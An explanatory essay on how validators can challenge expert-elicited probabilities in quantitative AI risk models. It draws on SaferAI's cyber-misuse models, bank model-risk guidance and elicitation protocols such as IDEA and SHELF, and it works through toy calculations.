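# Challenging Expert-Elicited Probabilities in AI Catastrophe Risk Models

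## What does an AI risk model ask experts for, and what can a validator not check?

Quantitative AI risk modelling means putting numbers on the harm that advanced AI systems might cause. Analysts describe scenarios, such as a criminal group using a chatbot to write malware, break each scenario into factors, and combine the factors into an estimate of risk. The scenarios and factors make up the risk model. (AI systems are also called "models", but "risk model" never refers to the AI system here.) The approach comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace it to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each failure a probability, and used these to calculate the probability of the accident.

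AI-enabled catastrophes have not happened, so AI risk modellers lack the kind of failure records that exist for pumps and valves. They therefore get many of their inputs by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or uncertainty ranges from people with relevant knowledge. A validator, a person or body independent of those who built the risk model, must then test the result.

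European regulation has given developers a reason to produce such estimates. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, though they may also show compliance by other means. According to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial copy of the text run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, signatories promise under Commitment 3 that for each systemic risk they identify, they will gather information, evaluate the AI system, model the risk (Measure 3.3), estimate it (Measure 3.4), and keep monitoring after release. Under Commitment 4, they use the estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether to go ahead. Measure 3.3, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) paraphrases it, calls for "at least state-of-the-art methods", informed by risk scenarios that the developer has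 already written. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that the drafters never defined the state of the art, and they find no consensus on it elsewhere. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission would start enforcing the underlying rules.

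### How a scenario becomes a number

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 that a statement of risk needs a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They insist on distinguishing an AI system's capabilities from the risk it poses, a distinction that developers' safety reports often blur. A score on a hacking benchmark, for example, is an input to a risk model. It measures what the system can do, but not how many people would use it to attack someone, whether they would succeed, or what the damage would be.

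Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, fill those gaps with a product of three terms:

expected harm per year = (attempts per year) × (probability that every step succeeds) × (harm per success)

For deliberate misuse, they split the first term again into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could affect the two separately. It may lead new people to try and may let existing attackers work faster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the same factors to cybercrime.

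The middle term usually takes the most work. If an attack has three steps, the probability that all three succeed is exactly p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where p₂ is the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first has, and p₃ the chance that the third succeeds given that the first two have. If an expert instead estimates each step without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, the product can be badly wrong.

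In a toy model, attackers make ten attempts a year at some catastrophic act, and each attempt has three steps that must all succeed. Three experts, A, B and C, give their probabilities.

| Expert | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

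Expert A expects one catastrophe every five years, B one every century, and C one every ten thousand years. A and C differ by a factor of 5 on the first step and 20 on each of the others, which seem like ordinary disagreements between people who know different things. Multiplied together, these differences make A's estimate 2,000 times C's. The toy model leaves out harm, but if the experts agreed on the harm per success, their estimates of expected harm would differ by the same ratios. The model also uses a single number from each expert for each factor, whereas Murray and colleagues use a range for every factor and combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor and multiplies the values together, thousands of times over.

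### What comes from records and what from belief

Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs into experimental data (benchmarks and other tests of AI systems), historical data (incident reports, threat intelligence) and expert judgment. Historical data mainly informs the baseline, the level of risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Murray and colleagues build their baselines from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and have a domain expert review each baseline.

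The evidence available for a baseline depends on the kind of harm. Cybercriminals attack constantly, so analysts can count attacks, though the counts are poor. For biological weapons, the main evidence is the lack of attacks in recent years, which Murray and colleagues treat as setting an upper bound. They see no baseline for scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control. The cyber baseline may not last. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers make AI part of their routine work, analysts will find it increasingly hard to observe what an attack without AI looks like.

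Experts matter most for estimating uplift, the increase in a risk factor caused by access to an AI system, relative to the baseline. An expert who gives a step a probability of 0.05 without AI and 0.10 with it is claiming an uplift of five percentage points, or a doubling, and if nothing else changes, the whole product doubles too. Murray and colleagues asked experts questions of roughly this form: if this is the hardest coding task that an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a crime group with full access to the system could develop this type of malware? Modellers can measure which tasks a system solves, but estimating the crime group's chance of success from that takes judgment. Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way to compensate for evaluations that do not capture real-world conditions. They add that experts with no prior data to calibrate on struggle to give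 informed answers, which means elicitation is hardest to do well in the cases where modellers most need it.

An expert's probability in this setting is a degree of belief. B's answer of 0.05 for step 3 means that B would be indifferent between winning a prize if the step succeeds and winning the same prize for drawing the one marked ball from an urn of twenty. C can look at the same evidence and answer 0.005 without making a mistake of logic or arithmetic. A validator therefore can't refute either answer by inspecting it alone.

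For an uncertain quantity, such as the damage from one attack, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Analysts can turn such answers into quantiles, which are values below which the expert puts a stated share of probability. If an expert is 90% confident in a range of \$2 million to \$400 million and splits the remaining 10% evenly between lower and higher values, then \$2 million is the 5% quantile, meaning the expert sees a 5% chance that the true damage is below \$2 million. Murray and colleagues treat these ranges as the expert's uncertainty about the quantity, separate from natural variation between attacks. Experts do not always separate the two, and a wide range can reflect either.

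Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen, and the true value will fall below their 5% quantile about one time in twenty. A single answer is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. To measure calibration, a validator needs many questions with known answers, and the central questions in a catastrophe model have no known answers.

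### Validation as banks practise it

Banks depend on models for lending and trading, and for fifteen years the main US guidance on checking those models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same text (OCC, 2011). The guidance gives validation three core elements. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, its assumptions and the evidence behind them, including whether the judgment that went into the model was well informed and carefully considered. Ongoing monitoring means checking that the model still works as conditions change, and comparing it with alternative models. Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's predictions with what later happened.

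All three rest on effective challenge, which is critical review by informed, independent people who have the standing to get a model changed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The OCC suggested looking for evidence of influence in actual cases where a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of what validators found. This test is demanding, and an outsider could apply it to an AI developer.

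This guidance is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced it with a shorter text, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and by the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators state that the new guidance is not enforceable. They excluded generative and agentic AI from it as "novel and rapidly evolving", and announced a request for information on banks' use of them. That exclusion concerns AI tools that a bank might run, so it may not cover a table of expert probabilities about AI. But the guidance is written for banks and concerns their financial losses, so it can serve only as an analogy for AI risk models.

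The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes challengers as people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. It drops the earlier detailed passages on reporting lines, pay, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers, as Orrick's law firm comparison, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes. The regulators now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure.

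The revision cut most of the technical detail on outcomes analysis but kept one sentence nearly intact. Both versions say that where a model relies on expert judgment, "quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment". This is sound advice for a bank, but nobody can run that test on an AI catastrophe model, which relies on expert judgment more heavily than most bank models do.

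### Outcomes analysis without outcomes

If a bank has 10,000 loans and its model gives each a 2% chance of default this year, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the number would rarely differ from that by more than 30. A single year with 300 defaults would be strong evidence against the model.

Expert A's figure in the toy model is also 2%, but it applies to each of ten attempts a year. The probability of a quiet year, in which no attempt succeeds, is 0.98¹⁰ (about 82%) on A's numbers, 99% on B's and 99.99% on C's. One quiet year therefore favours C over A only slightly. A validator would have to wait fifteen years on A's numbers, three hundred on B's and about thirty thousand on C's before an unbroken run of quiet years became less than 5% probable. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that their chances of success stay fixed. In practice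 those chances will change, because attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month, as Jackson and colleagues observe.

A single success would be far more informative, since at least one success in a year is about 1,800 times as probable on A's numbers as on C's, but that success would also be the catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes, yet the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. They contrast this with flood risk, where actuaries can check their models against flood records.

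Prevention makes even years without a catastrophe hard to interpret. Suppose a developer sees A's estimate, withholds the AI system or adds safeguards, and no catastrophe follows. The record would look the same whether A was right about a danger that the developer then removed or there was never much danger. To learn anything from the record, a validator would have to know what would have happened if the developer had not acted, and that estimate would also have to come from experts.

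Murray and colleagues fairly counter that a modeller who forecasts a tenfold rise in damages can be proved wrong, unlike one who writes that risk will rise "significantly". That holds for harms that occur every year, such as losses to cybercrime, though even there Jackson and colleagues warn that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that the usual vulnerability databases do not record whether AI played a part. It helps much less with the rare, extreme outcomes that may determine whether an AI system is released. Some single components of a risk model can be tested experimentally, but a good result on one step does not confirm the probability obtained by multiplying all the steps together.

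In 2011 the OCC allowed for models that a bank cannot validate before use because data are too scarce. The bank should document this, tell the people who rely on the results, and offset the uncertainty with other controls. The 2026 text has a similar passage on models used before validation is complete, although its example is an urgent business need. The OCC warned against relying on the high end of the experts' estimates as a cautious choice, since an extreme point on a distribution may not be conservative if the modellers got the distribution wrong. In the toy model, a developer who consulted only B and C and took the higher answer would plan for 0.01 successes a year, one-twentieth of A's figure.

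## How were the numbers in existing AI risk models produced?

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published nine risk models of cyberattacks by people using AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents the models and their results, and the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes the method. SaferAI produced a figure in dollars a year for each scenario, and it explains its choices in enough detail for an outsider to trace many of the numbers to their source.

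The method has six steps. The modellers choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate a baseline for each factor, match each factor with a test of AI capability, estimate uplift at several levels of that test, and combine the results by simulation. Every step relies on judgment, but estimating uplift relies on it most.

### Nine scenarios and their baselines

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI graded attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute, which runs from hobbyists to the top units of leading states. The categories that Murray and colleagues suggest as a starting point allow 560 combinations. The modellers narrowed these to nine by favouring attacks common in the past, dropping implausible ones and near-duplicates, and keeping only those where they expected AI to make a real difference. Because they selected for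 AI's expected effect, the share of the nine in which AI raises the risk is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

| Attacker | Target and aim | Expected annual loss with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Invoice fraud against smaller firms and banks | Up, by the most |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Up |
| One to three criminals | Theft and resale of login details | Up |
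| Syndicate of about ten | Disruption of online services | Up |
| Syndicate of about ten | Ransomware, small and medium firms | Up |
| Syndicate of about ten | Ransomware, large firms | Down |
| Highly capable institution | Sabotage of a regional power utility | Up |
| Highly capable institution | Sabotage of a major power utility | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Down |

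The modellers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 goals, called tactics. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, and they assumed that each tactic either succeeds or fails, with no partial success. An attacker may need the same tactic several times, but the expert gives one probability covering all of those uses.

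Smaller steps would be easier to estimate one at a time and to match with a test of AI. But every split forces the modellers to name particular routes, and they will miss some. Experts may also picture different routes at different steps, and Murray and colleagues warn that the product of their estimates may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

The modellers took most of their baseline data from the two or three years before the work, and they typically accepted the changes that their expert reviewers proposed. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the written reasons for them, before sending it to him. He objected to all three, which shows that he read closely and knew the field well enough to notice a planted error. The test can't reveal mistakes that he and the modellers shared, and SaferAI concedes that showing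 reviewers a finished model may shift their own estimates towards it.

### From a test score to a probability

The uplift estimates depend on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems), which SaferAI chose from about two dozen. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies have paid people rewards for finding.

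The experts estimated the value of each factor assuming that a given task was the hardest the attackers' AI system could solve. Such a system succeeds more than 90% of the time on that task and all easier ones, but mostly fails on harder ones. The experts repeated this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produced a rough curve from test score to probability. A modeller can then place a new AI system on the curve without consulting the experts again.

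This question is hard to answer because the expert has to infer a system's general abilities from one puzzle, and then infer how much those abilities would help a criminal. Some factors have little to do with the benchmark tasks. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, for example, but the modellers had to use them for the fraud scenario and for the stage of a ransomware attack at which the victim decides whether to pay. Many of the experts found it hard to infer an answer from the benchmark for that stage.

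Placing a real AI system on the scale takes further assumptions, because systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. BountyBench doesn't rank its tasks by difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank them in four different ways, merged the four lists, and asked a human expert to check part of the result. The best system for which they had BountyBench results had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These positions add up to 113, which falls between the sum of the first fourteen positions (105) and the sum of the first fifteen (120), so the modellers treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. It had actually failed twelve of those fourteen and solved three tasks ranked much harder. The procedure is explicit, but a validator could propose several others that would place the same system elsewhere on the scale.

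### Who supplied the estimates

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The paper calls them a convenience sample, meaning they were chosen from the suitable people available. The panel worked on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium firms. In each of two rounds, the organisers asked every expert for 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five task levels. Each estimate required a best guess, two bounds and a confidence level, so each expert had to give 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. The experts answered alone, then discussed their differences in an online meeting chaired by superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and then answered alone again. To limit the work, the organisers did not ask about factors that already had a baseline probability of 85% or more.

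Murray and colleagues estimate that expert elicitation takes each expert up to a month of part-time work per risk model. Doing this for all nine models was not feasible, so for eight of them SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate uplift. It prompted the model to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, in one round, and a human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. Most of the project's uplift figures therefore come from a single AI system. On the scenario that both the human panel and the simulated experts estimated, the human panel expected much larger increases in risk, in places by more than a factor of ten.

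### From the estimates to a distribution

SaferAI joins the factors in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows between them, and a rule for each quantity that gives its probabilities once the quantities pointing to it have known values. Here the arrows start at the benchmark scores. When an analyst sets the scores to a certain level, every factor downstream takes the distribution that the experts gave for that level. If B stands for the benchmark level and s₁ to sₙ for success at each step, the chance that the attack succeeds is

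P(success | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Each expert assumes only that the previous step succeeded. That is enough if an attacker must succeed at all the earlier steps to reach the next one. But SaferAI itself points out that attackers may use the tactics in a different order or return to one several times, so a validator should ask what the experts assumed when they answered.

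An attacker can complete some steps by more than one route. If the attacker can try two independent routes, one that works 30% of the time and another that works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 44%. Networks of this kind often include a small extra probability, called a leak, for routes the modellers did not think of. SaferAI set the leak to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimated chance of success. The modellers also left out any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

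Next, each expert's answers have to become a curve. For probabilities SaferAI fits a beta distribution, a flexible shape that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers it fits a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the curve for the number of criminal groups runs from 100 to 900 and peaks at the best guess of 200, the mean is (100 + 4 × 200 + 900) / 6 = 300. The mean is well above the best guess because the curve has a long upper tail.

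For each draw, the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's curves. This preserves the connections between an expert's answers, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the next. With the toy model's three experts, a third of the draws would come from each, and the average would be 0.07 successes a year. Expert A would account for 95% of that average.

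The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* annual loss, but leaves out the variation from one year to the next. If an expert were certain that each year had a 1% chance of a \$1 billion loss and otherwise no loss, the average would be \$10 million. The simulation would return exactly \$10 million on every draw, although no single year would have that loss. So the top 5% of SaferAI's distribution does not describe a one-in-twenty bad year. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk where rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and they advise modelling such losses separately. This is a serious gap in a catastrophe model, which is meant to estimate such losses.

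### What the nine models found

SaferAI ran each model with the baseline, the best AI of October 2025, and an imagined system that solves every benchmark task in the risk model. The middle level is now a year old. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected annual loss above the baseline, and the totals were higher still at the top level. Stronger attackers did not consistently gain more or less than weaker ones, and no single factor drove the increases across all scenarios. The modellers included two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger and better-defended targets. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this, and the power-utility pair's results were mixed.

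In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. This is partly explained by the language model's stated reasons, which were that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest is an artefact of the language model's tendency to replace the baseline curves, which often had long tails, with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the example above, suppose the estimator keeps the peak at 200 groups but gives a range of 100 to 300. The mean falls from 300 to 200, so the estimated number of attackers drops by a third although the best guess has not changed. SaferAI reports this problem and adds that the same effects lowered individual factors in three of the scenarios where the total rose.

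*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises readers not to base decisions on the exact figures for now. SaferAI thinks the results can still support relative judgments, such as which risks to deal with first, but that seems too generous for comparisons between scenarios. The narrowing of the curves distorts the results most where the baseline has the longest tail, so it can change the order of the scenarios as well as the size of the numbers. Comparing levels of AI within one scenario is safer, at least for the two levels whose curves came from the same estimator.

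The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not respond with new measures. The nine scenarios do not add up to total cyber risk, which someone deciding whether to release a system would want to know.

### The pilot behind the method

SaferAI had tried the central idea nine months earlier on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a cybercrime group was to succeed in developing malware, given that its earlier steps had succeeded. They told the experts that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts gave a probability for each of five Cybench tasks, whose first solve times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

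The organisers invited twenty people. Eleven accepted, nine attended the two-hour online workshop, and two of those left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, and the organisers then excluded two experts who had misunderstood the questions. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The pilot's main result is that the AI systems of the time raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

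That last range is wide largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought that solving competition puzzles proves little, because the puzzles are tidy and isolated while real operations are messy. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of the first group ended at 60%, 55% and 60%, and the two remaining members of the second group both ended at 33%. If nothing else in the risk model changed, the first group's average would multiply the total risk by 2.3 and the second group's by 1.3. Murray and colleagues note that the second group agreed more closely among themselves, but on the harder tasks that group consisted of only two people, who had just talked to each other.

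Both groups in the pilot had the same facts about what the AI could do, but they disagreed about whether solving such puzzles is evidence of anything that matters to a criminal. This disagreement may be the pilot's most useful finding, and more puzzle scores would not settle it. The later panel used a second benchmark whose tasks involve real security flaws. These tasks are closer to an actual attack, but the experts still had to judge whether success on them is evidence of anything that matters to a criminal.

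### Other ways to reach a number

Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), on bioterrorism and AI-enabled computer worms. It starts from a hypothetical test result rather than from benchmark scores. For example, how much more likely would an epidemic started by a lone attacker become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can complete some dangerous laboratory task? This helps a validator, because a later experiment could replace the assumed result with a measurement. Estimating the risk of an epidemic from that result would still require judgment.

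The same methodology paper discusses Rodriguez and colleagues, who instead estimate the resources an attack requires. They use more than 12,000 real incidents to look for steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's total resources, then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands hide small disagreements between experts, which is reasonable when nobody can tell a 3% risk from a 4% risk, but the gap between A and C in the toy model would still be visible.

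### What a validator can get hold of

For its size, the pilot is the more open of SaferAI's two elicitations. Its appendix lists anonymous individual estimates from both rounds, with short reasons, so readers can work out group averages like those above. One expert began at 75% on the easiest task and moved to 30% after a five-minute discussion, though that entry includes no reason. Murray and colleagues name the nine participants, one of whom also co-wrote the paper. But the table covers only seven people. The answers of the two excluded experts are apparently missing, and a validator would want to know how much their exclusion changed the averages. The study behind the 25% baseline had not yet been published. Each expert gave a single probability with no range, so the published uncertainty reflects disagreement between experts, not how unsure each of them was.

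The nine-model project discloses more about how it produced its numbers. SaferAI gives the formulas, the full difficulty rankings of both benchmarks, one baseline model as a worked example, and a summary of the panel's arguments on each factor. The methodology paper includes the prompts for the language model and the log of the test with falsified estimates. These details are enough for an outsider to find a mistake. To place the AI of October 2025 on the human panel's BountyBench scale, the modellers chose a task that they say ranks 13th, just inside the cut-off of 14, but their table ranks it 16th. If the table is right, their rule required the panel's next easier task, which ranks 3rd, and the human estimate of current uplift would probably be lower.

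The estimates themselves are harder to check. The body of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the panel's answers as averages, ranges and correlations, and SaferAI promised to release the experts' reasons, the code and the project's prompts separately. The simulation draws every factor from one expert at a time, so averages are not enough to rerun it. A validator would need each expert's 50 final answers, with their ranges, grouped by expert.

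## Were the right experts asked in the right way?

A validator who had every expert's answers could rerun SaferAI's simulation but would still not know whether to trust those answers at all. The answers can't be checked against outcomes, so the validator has to examine how they were produced: whom the organisers invited, what they asked, and what happened between an expert's first answer and the last. Researchers in other fields have worked on these problems for decades and have developed standard procedures, called protocols, from what they learned.

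### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and SSHAC

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, for two or more rounds. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who tried several protocols in an OECD project on measuring AI capabilities, say that anonymity protects against conformity and against dominant people who impose their views on a group. But in a pure Delphi study the experts don't talk to each other, so two who read a question differently may never find out.

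The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with group discussion. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it by asking each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. Asking for the bounds first is meant to stop experts from picking a best guess and then staying too close to it. The experts see one another's answers, discuss the evidence and the wording, and then make a second private estimate. Analysts combine the final estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) mentions a shorter version with three questions. SaferAI based its elicitations on IDEA, but its pilot left out the bounds, which are supposed to counter overconfidence.

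SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, instead asks the experts to agree on a single distribution. A facilitator first asks each expert privately for a plausible range, a median (the value the truth is equally likely to fall above or below) and quartiles, then shows the resulting curves side by side. The group discusses why the curves differ and agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to that judgment and tells the experts what it implies, such as a one-in-twenty chance of losses above \$2 billion, so that they can object. SHELF suits problems where each expert knows a different part of the answer. But it depends heavily on the facilitator, and Baret and colleagues warn that a badly managed group can fall into groupthink, polarisation or overconfidence. The agreed curve can also hide deep disagreement,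 so a validator should ask for the experts' private curves.

The US nuclear industry uses a much more elaborate procedure to assess earthquake hazard. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set it out in 1997 in NUREG/CR-6372, after two large studies had disagreed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated the guidance in 2018 in NUREG-2213. The procedure has four levels of effort and separates roles that the other protocols combine. Resource experts supply data, proponents argue for particular theories, and evaluators must weigh all the theories, including those they dislike, and describe the range of interpretations the evidence can support.

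| Level | Who evaluates | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | Mostly through the published literature |
| 2 | A small team | The team also contacts data holders and proponents |
| 3 | A larger team | Data holders and proponents debate at workshops |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, each with their own assessment, which a facilitator combines | Workshops, as at Level 3 |

Peer reviewers take part throughout. In the larger studies, they attend the workshops and comment on the study's substance and on whether the evaluators followed the procedure, while the study can still change. Reviewers who join early are not swayed by a finished model, as SaferAI's reviewers may have been, but they may come to see the study as partly their own. Higher-level studies can also take years, while developers release new AI systems every few months.

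Few organisers follow an elicitation protocol exactly. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe most practitioners as balancing best practice against practical constraints. A validator should therefore ask which steps the organisers skipped and what fault each one was meant to prevent.

### What exactly was the question?

The OECD project shows that it is hard to word questions clearly even about present-day AI. Computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from an adult literacy and numeracy test. Some rated AI's ability to answer those particular questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a broad skill. The organisers added longer instructions and worked examples in later rounds, but misunderstandings still came up. On numeracy, the experts' written reasons and discussion showed that they broadly agreed about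 what AI could do. Their ratings disagreed because of how the task was worded, so the ratings alone would have wrongly suggested a dispute about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran into a related problem with LEAP, its expert panel on AI. One question asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched events. FRI's report first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected this after readers objected. The two quantities are different. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. At least one participant later said he had answered the wrong question. FRI had a decent reason for its wording,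 since it wanted answers it could score later.

The same tension appears when someone tries to fix a typical question about AI catastrophe, such as "How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophic cyberattack in the next few years?"

| Phrase | How two experts might read it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will cause" | AI acts alone, or criminals use a chatbot | Name the kind of use |
| "catastrophic" | A billion dollars lost, or thousands dead | Set a measurable threshold |
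| "next few years" | Two years, or ten | Give dates |
| (nothing on evidence) | Newspaper reports, or an official finding | Name who decides, and by when |

A better version would be:

*What is the probability that a cyberattack beginning between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 cuts off power to at least one million customer accounts of a single electricity utility, each for at least 72 hours in a row, and that a national government agency of the affected country says in a public report by 31 December 2031 that the attackers used, or probably used, generative AI to write or run code for the attack? If no such report appears by then, the answer is no.*

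A validator can test the wording by inventing a few scenarios and having two people resolve each one separately. If the outage lasts 80 hours for 600,000 accounts and 20 hours for everyone else, both should answer no. Without the words "or probably used", the two would probably have disagreed about a scenario with a cautious official report.

With this repair, an expert who thinks such an attack likely but expects governments to keep quiet about AI should give a low number. It therefore helps to ask for three probabilities separately: that the outage happens, that the attackers used AI if it does, and that an agency says so if they did. The risk model doesn't need the last one. The second doesn't measure uplift, because the attackers might have succeeded without AI. To estimate uplift, the organisers have to ask how likely the same attack is when the attackers have access to the AI system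 and when they don't.

### Anchors and narrow ranges

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen. The 25% baseline in SaferAI's pilot gave the experts a common starting point, but if the true figure was 5%, it may have raised every later answer. Hemming and colleagues left past data and trends out of their questionnaire unless they were already public and the question was unclear without them. Giving each half of a panel a different plausible baseline and comparing the answers would test for anchoring directly. The pilot had only five usable sets of answers, so this test would have detected only a very large effect there.

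Overconfidence shows up in ranges that are too narrow, such as 80% ranges that contain the truth for only five questions in ten. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier work in which the four-question format reduced the problem. The format leaves analysts with a puzzle, though, because one expert may be 60% confident in their range and another 90%. A common solution is to stretch every range to the same confidence in a straight line. With best guess B, bounds L and U, stated confidence C and desired confidence S, the new bounds are

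L′ = B − (B − L) × S/C and U′ = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from an attack is \$40 million, with a range of \$10 million to \$100 million and 60% confidence. Stretching the range to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 1.5, which gives a range from minus \$5 million to \$130 million. An analyst would presumably cut the lower bound off at zero. Stretching the ratios between the best guess and the bounds instead gives roughly \$5 million to \$158 million. The expert endorsed neither range, and the choice between them matters most in the tail, which accounts for much of the risk in catastrophe models. The organisers should show the stretched range to the expert before the second estimate and record the expert's response.

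There is also some evidence on whether to ask for quantiles or probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats on 36 forecasting questions, using data from 1,147 participants. In the paper's simulation, measuring a forecaster's skill took fewer questions with the quantile format. But the quantiles ran from 5% to 95%, so the comparison provides little evidence about one-in-a-million events.

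### One in fifteen million

The most alarming evidence on response formats comes from FRI, which asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, from a coin flip to the one-in-ten-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller than the percentage answers.

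FRI changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the difference in answers. Separating their effects would require four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. It is also unclear which answer is closer to the truth. Percentages may raise estimates, because many people treat 1% as the smallest number they can write down, while a list of very rare events may lower them. FRI staff expected forecasters and specialists to be less affected than the public, which is plausible, but an effect one thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

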